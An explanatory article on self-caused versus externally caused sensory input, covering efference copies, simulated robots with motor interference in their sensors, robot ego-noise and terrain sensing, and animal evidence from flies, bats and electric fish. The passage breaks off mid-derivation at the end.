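# Self-caused sensory input: how an agent's own movement changes what it can tell about its environment, and what simulated robots have shown

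## What is the difference between self-caused and externally caused sensory input?

Self-caused sensory input is what an agent (anything that senses and acts, such as an animal or a robot) senses as a result of its own actions. When a person turns their head, the whole scene sweeps across their retinas, and when they talk, they hear their own voice. Externally caused input comes from anything other than the agent's own actions. Physiologists drew this distinction in the mid-twentieth century. Psychologists and people who build real or simulated robots have since had to deal with it too, because an agent that mistakes its own effects for outside events will react to things that never happened.

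The German physiologist Erich von Holst gave the standard example in 1954, and *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) quotes it. When a person shakes a tree branch, receptors in their skin and joints respond. The same receptors respond when the person rests a hand on the branch and the wind shakes it, so the two cases differ only in what moves the branch.

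In 1950, von Holst and his colleague Horst Mittelstaedt gave the name *reafference* to sensory input that an agent's own action causes. Physiologists use *afference* for signals that run from the sense organs to the central nervous system, and *efference* for commands that run out to the muscles. They had usually started with a stimulus and followed it through to a reflex. Hoffmann (2018), in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, recounts that von Holst and Mittelstaedt instead started with the outgoing command and asked what becomes of the afference it causes. Sensory input that something other than the agent's own action causes is called *exafference*. In Hoffmann's example, the image on the retina shifts when the gaze moves, which is reafference, and also when something in the surroundings moves, which is exafference.

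In *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021) use "reafference" for self-caused sensory episodes and "exafference" for externally caused ones, and never apply either word to the mechanisms that do the sensing. A jellyfish, for example, has small gravity-sensing organs called statocysts, in which a mineral grain shifts when the animal tilts. The signal is reafference if the jellyfish tilted because it swam and exafference if a wave tipped it over, although the organ sends the same sort of signal in both cases. Jékely and colleagues do allow for a sensor that only ever has exafferent episodes, such as a light detector that sets the daily rhythm of an organism fixed to one spot, since nothing the organism does will change the daylight. But an organism that stays in one place can still have reafference. A sponge pumps water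 through its body to feed, and cells that probably sense flow sit in the path of the current it makes.

An agent can't tell from a sensory signal alone whether its own movement caused it. *The Sensation Modulating Network*, a 2026 paper on how a body could come to tell itself from the world, explains that a sensor reading depends jointly on the state of the world and the agent's own pose, so a change in the reading could come from either. Without some way to separate them, every saccade (a quick jump of the eyes) would look like an event in the world. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt thought the nervous system solves this by comparing the incoming signal with an efference copy, which is a copy of the motor command. Later researchers added a forward model, a mechanism that predicts the sensory result of the command. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms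 and future embodied AI*, include the circuits that separate self-generated from world-generated outcomes among their five examples of how brains build models of the world by acting in it.

### Three ways to change a light reading

Reafference, as defined above, covers two different things, and much of the later argument depends on the distinction between them. Garner and Egbert (2022) draw this distinction in *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli*, using a small wheeled robot with two light sensors.

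If a robot sits still while a lamp in front of it switches on and off, its sensor readings rise and fall only because of the lamp. This is a simple example of exafference, or externally caused sensory input.

When the lamp stays on and fixed in place while the robot drives around, the robot's own movement causes every change in its sensor readings. If the robot stopped, the readings would stay constant.

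Finally, the lamp could be removed and the robot wired so that its motors stimulate its light sensors directly. The readings would still change as it drives, but there would be no light to detect. This is *motor-driven interference*, the direct stimulation of a sensor by the agent's own motor activity. Roboticists call it ego-noise, and the usual example is noise from a robot's motors getting into its sensors.

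Driving past the lamp and driving in the dark both produce reafference, since in both the robot's action causes the change. The two cases differ in whether moving the lamp would change the readings if the motor commands stayed exactly the same. In the lit room it would, but in the dark room there is no lamp to move, and the readings depend on the motors alone. Suppose the robot has a single forward-facing sensor and turns left on the spot, a quarter turn each second. If the reading peaks after one second, the lamp was on the robot's left. If it peaks after three seconds, the lamp was on its right. The robot caused the peak by turning, but the lamp's position determined when the peak came, so the timing carries information that did not come from the robot. Garner and Egbert describe the robot's activity as inducing the change and its spatial relationship with the environment as determining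 it.

Living things routinely use self-caused sensory input to learn about their surroundings. Jékely and colleagues give the example of *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that swims to find out whether a chemical gradient is present. Its swimming causes the signal it uses to learn about the water around it.

Outside a simulation, the three situations rarely, if ever, occur in pure form. Garner and Egbert illustrate this with someone watching a film. Looking at the screen is close to the still robot's situation, except that the viewer blinks and moves their eyes. Glancing around the room is close to the robot driving past a lamp, except that the film is still flickering and the viewer's own body shows at the edge of their vision. Scratching their nose brings a hand into view, which is about as self-caused as vision gets, but how the hand looks still depends on the room's lighting and the film.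 The three situations are therefore better thought of as points on a range. Wilkins and Stathis point out that if an agent has to learn from experience and only ever receives the mixture, it is not obvious how it could learn to model the reafferent part alone.

### The loop, and what an agent can tell apart

What an agent senses affects what it does, and what it does affects what it senses next. Researchers call this cycle the *sensorimotor loop*. *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, a 2015 paper, describes its stages. A controller (a brain or its equivalent) sends signals to the actuators, which act on the environment. The controller gets information about the world and the body, including the state of the actuators, only through the sensors. Then the cycle repeats. The regular ways in which input changes as the agent moves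 are called *sensorimotor contingencies*, and some theories of perception are based entirely on them.

*How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents* (2021) models simple simulated agents whose sensors are influenced only by the world, so an action can affect sensing only through the world. In Garner and Egbert's robot, motor-driven interference adds a direct connection from each motor to a sensor.

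Two environments are *distinguishable* for an agent if some behaviour available to it produces different sensor histories in them. For example, suppose two dark rooms with black walls each have a lamp on the north wall, and one also has an identical lamp opposite it on the south wall. A robot stands in the middle facing north, with one forward-facing sensor that detects nothing 90 degrees or more to the side. If the robot is bolted to the floor, it gets the same reading in both rooms, so they are indistinguishable for it. If it can turn to face south, the reading falls to zero in both rooms as it turns, then rises again only in the room with two lamps. Whether the robot can distinguish the rooms therefore depends on whether it can turn, because only the input it causes by turning differs between them.

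Weinstein and LaValle (2024), in *Equivalent Environments and Covering Spaces for Robots*, give the formal version. They describe an environment by a set of possible states, a starting state, a function $p$ that gives the state where any sequence of motor commands $u$ leaves the robot, and a function $h$ that gives the sensor reading in each state. Two environments are then indistinguishable exactly when

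$$h(p(u)) = h'(p'(u)) \quad \text{for every command sequence } u,$$

where the primes mark the second environment. They require the robot to have the same sensors and actuators in both. A single command sequence for which the two sides differ is enough to make the environments distinguishable.

However, moving doesn't always let an agent tell two environments apart. One of Weinstein and LaValle's examples compares a circle with an infinite line. For instance, a robot that can only move forwards or backwards could be in a closed ring corridor with one lamp, or in a straight, endless corridor with identical lamps spaced exactly one ring-length apart. However far it goes in either direction, it gets the same readings in both, so it can't find out which corridor it is in by exploring.

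The definition also sets an upper limit on what an agent can tell apart, because it concerns the agent's full history of commands and readings. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023), which builds on the same idea of a history, states the underlying assumption that the agent has perfect memory. A robot can fail to separate two rooms that are distinguishable for it in principle if its controller forgets quickly or never makes the turn that would reveal the difference.

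### What a simulated robot is

Much of the evidence about how agents cope with self-caused input comes from simulated robots. Garner and Egbert's robot is typical and simple enough to describe almost completely.

The simulated world is an infinite flat plane with one lamp. The robot is a circle of radius 0.25 with a motor-driven wheel on each side, and two coordinates and the direction it faces describe where it is. Each motor's activity ranges from −1 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards). The sum of the two activities sets the robot's speed and whether it moves forwards or backwards, and their difference sets how sharply it turns. Its two light sensors sit 60 degrees to the left and right of the front. A sensor's reading increases as it turns towards the lamp or gets closer to it, and is zero when the lamp is 90 degrees or more from the direction the sensor faces. The program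 calculates the readings, passes them to the controller, gets two motor values back and moves the robot a tiny distance. It repeats this a hundred times per unit of simulated time.

The controller is a *continuous-time recurrent neural network*, or CTRNN, a small network of differential equations. Each neuron $i$ has an activation $y_i$ that changes smoothly according to

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_j \omega_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \beta_j) + I_i.$$

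The term $-y_i$ makes the activation decay when nothing sustains it. The sum adds up the outputs of the other neurons, each squashed to between 0 and 1 by the function $\sigma$ and weighted by the connection strength $\omega_{ji}$. The bias $\beta_j$ sets how easily neuron $j$ becomes active. $I_i$ is input from outside the network, which only the neurons attached to the sensors receive. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron responds. "Recurrent" means that the connections form loops, so the network's response to a flash of light depends on its activity just before the flash. Garner and Egbert use ten neurons, with two for input, two that drive the motors, and six in between. CTRNNs are old by the standards of machine learning, but people still use them, for instance to steer the simulated animals in *Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*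 (2026).

A *genetic algorithm* finds the connection strengths, biases and time constants by repeatedly selecting the better candidate controllers and copying them with random changes. Garner and Egbert keep a population of 50. The task is *phototaxis*, moving towards a light and staying near it. In each generation, every controller drives the robot in four trials, with the lamp in a different direction each time. The score depends on the robot's squared distance from the lamp at each moment, and later moments count for more, so a robot that reaches the lamp and stays there scores better than one that passes by. The algorithm then pairs the controllers at random and replaces the worse of each pair with a mutated copy of the better one. This repeats until the scores stop improving.

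The score does not specify how the robot should reach the lamp. It does not reward separating self-caused input from external input, or predicting anything. If a controller ends up doing either, it is because doing so helped the robot stay near the light.

Simulation suits the question because the experimenter can turn self-caused input on and off exactly, which is hard to do with a live animal. In Garner and Egbert's robot, each input neuron receives, up to a fixed scaling factor,

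$$s' = (1-\lambda)\,s + \lambda\,\psi(m),$$

where $s$ is the true light reading, $m$ is the activity of the motor on the same side, $\psi$ is a function that turns motor activity into interference, and $\lambda$ sets the mix. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a light reading of 0.8 and interference of 0.2 give $s' = 0.5$. So do a light reading of 0.2 and interference of 0.8. The controller gets the 0.5 and nothing else, while the experimenter has both parts on file for every step of the run.

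Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the interference and gives a baseline. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ adds interference but also halves the light signal, which alone might make a robot evolve differently. Garner and Egbert therefore also evolved a control population with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\psi(m) = 0$, where the light is dimmer but the motors add nothing. Anything the other populations do that the control doesn't is probably due to the interference. The experimenter can also remove the interference to one sensor after evolution has finished and see what stops working. Because the simulation has no randomness during a run, two runs from the same starting point differ only in what the experimenter changed.

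Simulated robots are less realistic than animals, and Garner and Egbert say they don't expect people to use the same strategies as a two-wheeled robot. A ten-neuron controller that copes with interference it causes itself proves that its strategy is possible, and having so few neurons often makes it possible to work out how the strategy works. Only work on animals can show whether any animal does the same.

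## When does self-caused input hide the environment, and when does it reveal it?

The light-sensing robot that Garner and Egbert simulated never gets a clean reading of the light once they switch its interference on. Its controller receives

$$s' = (1-\lambda)\,s + \lambda\,\psi(m),$$

where $s$ is the true light reading and $\lambda$ is the share taken by the interference $\psi(m)$ from motor activity $m$. Let $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\psi(m) = m^2$, which Garner and Egbert used in one of their experiments. If the light is 0.64 and the motor is off, the controller receives 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. If there is no light and the motor runs at 0.8, the controller receives 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 again. So a reading of 0.32 could mean a fairly bright light or no light at all. It could also mean something in between, such as a light of 0.39 with the motor at 0.5.

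A controller that also knows $m$ and $\psi$ can undo the mixing exactly:

$$s = \frac{s' - \lambda\,\psi(m)}{1-\lambda}.$$

With the motor at 0.8, this gives (0.32 − 0.32) / 0.5 = 0, and with the motor off it gives 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64, both correct. Garner and Egbert chose the mixture so that subtraction would work. They call it non-saturating, meaning that the interference never gets strong enough to stop the reading from changing with the light.

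If the robot keeps $m$ constant, it can detect changes in the light without knowing $m$, because the interference shifts every reading by the same amount. With the motor at a steady 0.8, the reading runs from 0.32 in the dark to 0.82 in the brightest light, and with the motor off it runs from 0 to 0.5. In both cases, a light that brightens by 0.2 raises the reading by 0.1. But the robot can't determine the light's absolute brightness without knowing the size of the shift.

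### When the sensor or the prediction falls short

Real sensors have a maximum reading. Suppose a sensor reads $s + m^2$ but can't go above 1. With the motor at 0.8, the interference is 0.64, so lights of 0.4 and 0.9 would give 1.04 and 1.54, and the sensor reads 1 for both. Even a controller that knows $m$ and $\psi$ perfectly can work out only that the light is at least 0.36. If the robot slows its motor to 0.2, the interference falls to 0.04 and the same lights read 0.44 and 0.94, so it can tell them apart unless it always has to run at 0.8.

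In Garner and Egbert's model, the neurons that receive sensor input can come close to saturating, although the sensors themselves don't saturate. Near the top of a neuron's output range, a large change in input barely changes the output. In one experiment, the interference rises and falls in a wave, and its peaks push the input neurons close to their maximum output. A flash of light that falls entirely within a peak then has almost no effect on the rest of the network.

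Subtraction also fails when the prediction of the interference is imprecise. Say the controller expects interference $\hat\psi$ when the true value is $\psi$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its estimate of the light is

$$\hat s = \frac{s' - 0.5\,\hat\psi}{0.5} = s + (\psi - \hat\psi),$$

so any error in predicting the interference goes straight into the estimate of the light. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, two lights that differ by $\Delta$ end up $\Delta/\sigma$ standard deviations apart in a single reading. For example, if $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, they are two standard deviations apart, and a controller that guesses whichever light is closer to its estimate will be wrong about 16% of the time (assuming bell-shaped errors). If $\sigma = 0.2$, they are only half a standard deviation apart, and it will be wrong about 40% of the time, which is not much better than tossing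 a coin.

For other values of $\lambda$, the separation is $(1-\lambda)\Delta/(\lambda\sigma)$, so cutting the interference's share from 0.5 to 0.2 makes it four times larger. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 readings also raises the separation from half a standard deviation back to two. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent error. A controller that always predicts interference of 0.54 when it is 0.64 will detect a light of 0.1 in the dark, however many readings it takes.

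The robot can also make lights easier to tell apart by moving slowly. Suppose the prediction is typically off by 10% of the interference. The error is then 0.064 at $m = 0.8$ and 0.004 at $m = 0.2$, so two lights that differ by 0.1 are 1.6 standard deviations apart when the robot moves fast and 25 apart when it moves slowly.

A real robot shows the same kind of effect. Fulcher, Caporale and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Gait Design on Proprioceptive Sensing of Terrain Properties*, walked a 12 kg four-legged robot over sand to see whether it could measure the sand's strength with its feet, which would be useful on other planets. The robot estimates the force on each foot from its motors, but some of that force comes from accelerating its own leg and has to be separated from the push of the ground.

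In a slow crawl, three legs hold the body still while the fourth presses into the sand at 8 cm per second. In an ordinary trot, the feet hit the sand at more than 50 cm per second and sink in for 10 to 80 milliseconds. Estimates made during the crawl closely tracked the sand's true strength at all three levels of compaction. Estimates made during the trot were more scattered and too high at every level, although they still separated loose sand from firm sand.

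The difference was larger when they put a brittle plaster crust on the sand and had the robot flag a break whenever the force on a foot suddenly dropped. On steps where no crust broke, the robot gave 3 false alarms out of 73 when crawling and 56 out of 64 when trotting. It caught every real break when trotting, but only because it flagged nearly every step. When crawling, it missed 4 of 11 real breaks.

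When the robot trots, it runs software meant to remove the effect of the leg's own inertia, but Fulcher and colleagues concluded that the software can't do so completely. This probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the gaits, because the crawl also gives the robot far more measurements per step and a steadier body. Speed also changes how the sand behaves. A foot that hits fast has to push the grains out of the way, which adds a force that grows with the square of the speed. This added force depends on both the robot's movement and the ground, so the robot can't predict it from its own motor activity alone.

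### Interference that depends on the environment

Footsteps are a familiar case of this. Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition*, want walking security robots to hear things like screams and sirens over the noise of their own legs. They point out that the sound of a footstep depends on the mass, stiffness and damping of the floor, so one fixed model of the robot's noise isn't good enough. The mixed-sensor equation then becomes

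$$s' = (1-\lambda)\,s + \lambda\,\psi(m, E),$$

where $E$ stands for whatever in the environment affects the interference.

One way to separate a robot's own noise from outside sounds is to record the robot walking around the kind of place it will patrol. Software can pick out the clips that are mostly robot noise because that noise recurs in clip after clip, while outside sounds come and go. Researchers then mix those clips with a large collection of other sounds and train a neural network to recover the other sounds. On two-legged and four-legged robots, this separated the sounds better than the existing methods they compared it with.

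Removing the sound of its own footsteps is right when a robot is detecting sirens, but it also discards information about the floor. Suppose that $\psi = k m^2$, with $k = 1$ on tile and $k = 0.5$ on carpet, and that the building is silent. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a robot walking at $m = 0.8$ reads 0.32 on tile and 0.16 on carpet. A robot standing still reads 0 on both, so it has to make noise to tell the floors apart. If the walking robot subtracts all the sound it caused, it also reads 0 on both.

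What the robot can learn about the floor depends on the prediction it subtracts. If it predicts the noise from its motor activity alone, assuming an average floor with $k = 0.75$, it expects 0.24 on either surface. Subtracting that leaves 0.08 on tile and −0.08 on carpet, so the prediction error identifies the floor. A perfect prediction would already account for the floor, so subtracting it would leave nothing to learn from.

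An outside sound can make carpet give the same reading as tile. At $m = 0.8$, the robot reads 0.32 both on carpet with an outside sound of 0.32 and on tile with no outside sound. It can tell them apart by stopping, because it will then read 0.16 on the carpet and 0 on the tile. This works as long as the outside sound stays steady for long enough.

Several groups have built robots that use their own noise this way. Valada and Burgard (2017), in *Deep Spatiotemporal Models for Robust Proprioceptive Terrain Classification*, put a microphone next to the wheel of a small robot and drove it over nine kinds of indoor and outdoor ground. A neural network identified the ground from 300-millisecond sound clips with 98.76% accuracy. The best of the older methods they tried, which rely on hand-chosen sound features, reached 89.93%. No location contributed clips to both the training and the validation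 data, so the network couldn't succeed just by recognising a place.

A robot's noise also includes sounds that have little to do with the ground, such as the whine of its motors, and subtracting these has had mixed results. Özkul (2012), in *Acoustic Surface Perception Through the Ground Interaction of Compliant Legs*, recorded a six-legged robot on surfaces including carpet, marble and grass. She isolated stretches of motor noise, checking by ear that they contained no footsteps, and subtracted their average spectrum from the recordings. This improved accuracy by about 3% at most. Özkul suspects that the sound of each impact was still fading while the legs swung round to the next step, so the subtraction erased some useful information about the surface, but says she ran too few tests to be sure.

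*Acoustic surface perception from naturally occurring step sounds*, by Ozkul, Saranlı and Yazıcıoğlu (2013), described the sounds as carrying information about both the surface and the robot. According to Valada and Burgard, the article found that removing the motor noise made classification worse. They also describe a different six-legged robot, by Christie and Kottege, for which subtracting motor noise raised the rate of correct detections from 92.9% to 95.1%. That system runs in real time on seven types of terrain, according to *Terrain classification using legged robots*, a page from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. All of these effects are small, and in practice it seems hard to remove the motor noise without also removing some of the sound from the ground.

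A robot that uses its own noise still has to allow for how it is moving. In the floor example, walking at $m = 0.8$ on carpet gives the same reading as walking at about $m = 0.57$ on tile. Villemure, Silveira and Marshall (2025), in *Terrain Classification for the Spot Quadrupedal Mobile Robot Using Only Proprioceptive Sensing*, encountered this problem with Spot, a commercial four-legged robot. They classified concrete, grass and rocks mostly by how much signals from the robot's body, such as joint movements and foot forces, fluctuated over half a second. They trained the classifier at 1 metre per second.

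Villemure and colleagues' classifier was 97% accurate in recordings at that speed and 94% accurate at half that speed. When it classified the ground while a person steered the walking robot, accuracy was 87% at the normal speed setting and 75% at the slow one, and it did poorly at the fast one. Villemure and colleagues think this is because walking speed directly affects how much the signals fluctuate, and their classifier had no way to correct for speed. Valada and Burgard recorded their robot at speeds from 0.1 to 1 metre per second, which may be part of why their network worked at different speeds.

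### Making a signal in order to sense

Terrain classifiers use noise that the robot would make anyway, but some animals make a signal specifically to learn from what comes back. A bat calls and listens for the echo, and the delay tells it how far away an object is. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so the echo from a wall 1 metre away arrives 5.8 milliseconds after the call, and the echo from half a metre away arrives after 2.9 milliseconds. If the bat's brain subtracted everything the call caused, it would remove the echo too. But the call itself can drown out the echo, because it is far louder and reaches the bat's ears first. Many bats contract a muscle in the middle ear as they call, which briefly makes their hearing less sensitive and keeps the call from overwhelming it.

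*Saranga* (2026) describes a palm-sized drone that finds obstacles with ultrasound. The drone's pulses reveal trees by producing echoes, but its propellers hide them by producing ultrasound that easily drowns the echoes out. The drone can't slow its propellers, as a wheeled robot could slow its wheels, because it needs the thrust to stay in the air. Its builders put a shield between the propellers and the sensors, which increased the detection range from 1 metre to 2. In terms of the equation, the shield reduces $\lambda$. Bats deal with weak echoes partly by making loud calls, which can reach 140 decibels at 10 cm.

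A robot can also use its own propeller or motor noise to detect walls, because the noise echoes off them. Saqib, Deleforge and Jensen (2021) tested this in simulation in *Detecting acoustic reflectors using a robot's ego-noise*. Their method estimates the distance to a wall from the arrival times of the echoes, and it was accurate up to 1 metre. When the robot was loud, the method outperformed an earlier one in which the robot plays a test sound.

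Work on real drones is also moving toward using the drone's own sound to sense walls. *Blind as a bat* (2023) fitted a small drone with a buzzer and located walls to within about 8 cm in flight. The drone was less accurate than a ground robot, which suggests that it needs to handle propeller noise better. The paper proposes eventually using that noise in place of the buzzer. *Acoustic Beamforming for Object-relative Distance Estimation and Control in Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2023) describes a set-up in which a four-rotor drone rides on a moving arm with two microphones facing a wall. A small onboard computer estimates the distance to the wall from the sound of the rotors, and the arm uses the estimate to keep the drone at a chosen distance.

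Weakly electric fish do something similar with electricity. An organ in the tail produces a weak electric field around the body, and receptors in the skin measure it. An object that conducts better than the water, such as another animal, increases the current through the nearby skin, while a stone reduces it. The fish can therefore find objects in complete darkness, but only while producing the field. A second type of receptor detects the faint fields that prey give off. The fish's own discharge interferes with these receptors, and the brain cancels much of that interference.

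### Measuring the effect of action on perception

An early attempt to measure how action affects perception came from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in simulation. *The Evolution of Sensorimotor Functionality* (Bedau, 1994) simulates a population of agents on a grid with heaps of energy to eat. Each agent senses whether each of five squares, its own and the four next to it, holds at least a threshold amount of energy. That gives 32 possible sensory states, and the agent's inherited rules specify a move for each one. Agents that run out of energy die, and agents that collect enough reproduce, with occasional random changes to the rules.

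Bedau distinguishes two ways an agent's actions can affect its perception: directly, by changing which place it senses, as in walking into the kitchen, and indirectly, by changing the place itself, as in opening the refrigerator door. Fulcher's robot has an indirect effect when its foot breaks the crust. Motor-driven interference is neither kind of effect, and Bedau's agents don't have any because their sensors respond only to the energy on the grid.

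He measures both effects with Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the proportion of cases in which the sensory state is $s$. Entropy is 0 bits if the state is always the same and 5 bits if all 32 states are equally common. The size of the direct effect is the difference between the entropy of what the agents actually sense and the entropy of what they would sense if they were spread over every square. The size of the indirect effect is the difference in this second entropy between agents that evolve by natural selection and agents that move at random.

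Both effects appeared when selection was operating and were strongest at thresholds of roughly 1 to 50, on a scale where the heaps peak at 255. These thresholds let an agent tell squares with food from empty ones, and agents were also best at finding energy at these thresholds. When the agents moved at random, the direct effect almost vanished.

These measures show that action changed what the agents sensed, but not whether the agents could learn anything from the change. Bedau notes that entropy measures raw information, useful or not, and the population that performed best was far from having the highest entropy. If a robot's motors made its light readings fluctuate in a dark room, it would have high sensory entropy but learn nothing about the room.

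A better test is to compare which environments the agent can tell apart with and without the self-caused input. The input hides the difference between two environments if the agent could reliably tell them apart without it but can't with it, whatever the agent does. It is neutral if the agent can tell them apart either way, as when the input is constant or the agent can subtract it exactly. It reveals the difference if the agent can tell them apart only because of it, as with the walking robot on tile and carpet. The result depends on how the self-caused input combines with the external signal and on what the agent can do, such as slow down, stop or call louder. It can also differ from one pair of environments to another, since footsteps that hide whether a siren is sounding can still help the robot tell carpet from tile.

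## Can an agent predict its own effects and subtract them?

Some animals can predict the effects of their own actions and subtract them. The best evidence comes from African electric fish, whose brains learn how the fish's own electric pulses affect its sensors and cancel that effect. People's brains also seem to predict what their own touch will feel like, although researchers disagree about whether they then subtract the prediction. Engineers have built robots that predict and subtract their own effects too, but they had to choose the conditions in which the robots learned.

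An eye movement is a simple example of the mechanism. Suppose a person shifts their gaze 10 degrees to the right while a bird in view flies 2 degrees to the right. The brain sends a motor command to the eye muscles and an efference copy of it to the areas that process vision. The brain can't subtract a motor command from an image, so a forward model first uses the copy to predict that the whole image will slide 10 degrees to the left. In the actual input, the background slides 10 degrees to the left and the bird only 8. Subtracting the predicted motion leaves none for the background and 2 degrees to the right for the bird, and the brain attributes this remaining motion to the world.

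In von Holst and Mittelstaedt's original version, as Jékely and colleagues describe it, the animal passes only this remainder to higher control centres, as a sign of an outside event. As with the light-sensing robot, any error in the prediction ends up in the remainder. If tired muscles move the eye 9 degrees instead of the predicted 10, the subtraction leaves 1 degree of movement across the whole background, and the room seems to jump.

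### The fly in the striped drum

*Das Reafferenzprinzip* (von Holst and Mittelstaedt, 1950) set out this mechanism, and the most famous evidence for it came from the drone fly *Eristalis*. The fly walked inside a drum painted with vertical black and white stripes. When the drum rotated, the fly closely followed its rotation. This *optomotor reflex* helps an insect stay on course, because if a gust of wind spins the insect, turning with the scene undoes the spin. But when the drum was still, the fly could turn freely, even though its turns swept the stripes across its eyes. Something must stop the reflex from turning the fly back.

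The simplest explanation is that the reflex switches off whenever the fly decides to turn. To test this, von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted the fly's head upside down about the long axis of its body and held it there with wax. This swapped left and right in everything the fly saw. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, recounts that the fly moved fairly normally in the dark but circled continuously in the light, sometimes clockwise and sometimes anticlockwise.

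The swap affected the fly's own turns, so the reflex must have been on during them. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the fly compares what it sees with an efference copy. When a normal fly turns left, the stripes sweep right. The copy predicts this sweep, and subtracting it leaves nothing to trigger the reflex. When the fly with the twisted head turns left, the stripes appear to sweep left. Subtracting a predicted sweep to the right doubles the apparent motion, and the reflex turns the fly further left, which makes the stripes sweep faster.

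However, the spinning doesn't prove that the fly has an efference copy. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, point out that Mittelstaedt himself showed this a year later. The fly could simply add its own turning activity to a reflex that never stops working. A little algebra shows why. Let $u$ be the turning speed that the fly's command would produce on its own, $g$ the strength of the reflex and $\omega$ the fly's actual turning speed. In a still drum with no efference copy, the stripes move across the eye at $-\omega$, so

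$$\omega = u - g\omega, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \omega = \frac{u}{1+g}.$$

The reflex slows the turn but doesn't prevent it. With the head twisted, the sign of the visual motion flips and the equation becomes $\omega = u + g\omega$. If $g$ is greater than 1, the reflex adds more speed than the fly already has, so the fly spins faster and faster until it reaches its limit. With an efference copy, the normal fly turns at exactly $\omega = u$, but the fly with the twisted head still spins out of control, so both accounts predict the spinning.

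They differ in how strong a command a normal turn needs. By the same algebra, a fly without an efference copy follows a rotating drum at $g/(1+g)$ of the drum's speed. If it turns at 80% of the drum's speed, $g$ is 4, and its voluntary turns are a fifth of what the command would produce without visual feedback. The fly could compensate by sending a command five times as strong.

Heisenberg and Wolf found better evidence in fruit flies. They glued each fly to a device that measured how hard it was trying to turn, and a motor rotated the surrounding scene to match. The flies tried to turn in bursts of about half a second, long enough for Heisenberg and Wolf to control what the flies saw during a burst. When the scene moved as it would in a real turn, the flies didn't react. When it moved the opposite way, they made a fast, vigorous turn. They would have ignored both movements if their reflex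 had been off, and should have reacted to both if they had no efference copy. Heisenberg and Wolf concluded that an efference copy suppresses visual motion in the direction that the turn should cause, which doesn't require the fly to predict the exact speed.

### Which movements does the brain compensate for?

The American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry independently arrived at a similar idea in 1950. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how he rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180 degrees and covered the other with foil. The fish circled, much as the fly did. Sperry then removed different parts of the brain and the balance organs, but the circling stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum (a visual area of the brain) that received input from the rotated eye. He inferred that visual signals meet motor signals there, and named the motor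 signals *corollary discharge*.

About a century earlier, the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz noted that the world seems to move if you press gently on your eyeball, but stays still if you move the eye with its own muscles. You cause both movements, but when you press, the command goes to your finger instead of your eye muscles, so the brain has no copy of an eye command from which to predict how the image will shift. The brain can therefore treat input you caused as external if it doesn't predict that input.

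The physiologist Charles Sherrington objected in 1900 that muscles have their own sense of movement, so the brain might not need a copy of the command. Fukutomi and Carlson describe two ways to find out which signal the brain is using. An experimenter can move the animal's eye, which gives the brain feedback when it has sent no command, or paralyse the muscles, so that the brain sends commands but gets no feedback.

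These tests give different results in different animals. Some visual neurons in crayfish stop responding to moving objects while the animal moves its eyes, but they also stop when an experimenter moves the eyes, so feedback must cause at least part of the suppression. Crickets, however, use a motor signal. A male's song exceeds 100 decibels at the source, and his hearing becomes less sensitive during each chirp. When Poulet and Hedwig cut the nerves that could carry feedback from singing, the hearing neurons were still inhibited in time with the commands to the wings. They also found a neuron that carries the signal. Activating it suppressed the hearing neurons, and silencing it removed the inhibition.

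*Compensatory eye movements during voluntary head and neck movements* compared head turns that people made themselves with turns someone else made for them. The eyes turn opposite to the head to keep the view steady, and they did so sooner and faster relative to the head when people turned their own heads. The balance organs, eyes and neck receive almost the same input in both cases, so the motor command probably accounts for the difference.

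### What electric fish learn to cancel

Mormyrids, a family of weakly electric fish from Africa, are unusually convenient for studying efference copies. A drug that paralyses the muscles also stops the electric organ from discharging, but the brain keeps sending the command to discharge. Researchers can record each command near the tail and deliver an artificial pulse at any time.

The fish have three kinds of electrical receptor, and the brain uses the motor signal differently for each. For the receptors that detect other fish's pulses, the brain briefly blocks the response to the fish's own pulse. For the receptors that use the fish's own pulse to sense nearby objects, it strengthens responses that arrive 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command.

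The receptors that detect the faint fields of prey ring for 100 to 200 milliseconds after each of the fish's own pulses, about as long as the usual gap between pulses. If the brain blocked their signals for that long after every pulse, the fish could hardly ever sense its prey.

The neuroscientist Curtis Bell discovered a different mechanism when he recorded from neurons in the electrosensory lobe, where signals from these receptors enter the brain. He delivered an artificial pulse after each command. At first the pulse made a neuron's firing rise and fall in a complicated pattern, but over several minutes the response shrank. When Bell stopped the pulses, the neuron began responding to the command alone, with a pattern that looked like the original response turned upside down. This *negative image* then faded.

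Researchers have a good idea of how the neurons learn this prediction. Each neuron receives input from the receptors and from many fibres that carry the efference copy, and different fibres are active at different times after the command. A fibre's connection to the neuron weakens if the fibre is active around the time the neuron fires, and otherwise strengthens slightly. If the pulse causes extra firing 30 milliseconds after the command, the fibres active at that moment weaken until the extra firing stops. If it causes a pause at 60 milliseconds, the fibres active then strengthen until they fill it.

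A simplified version of the rule shows how the learning proceeds. Let $s_k$ be the change in firing that the pulse causes at delay $k$ after the command, and $p_k$ the change that the fibres cause. After each pulse,

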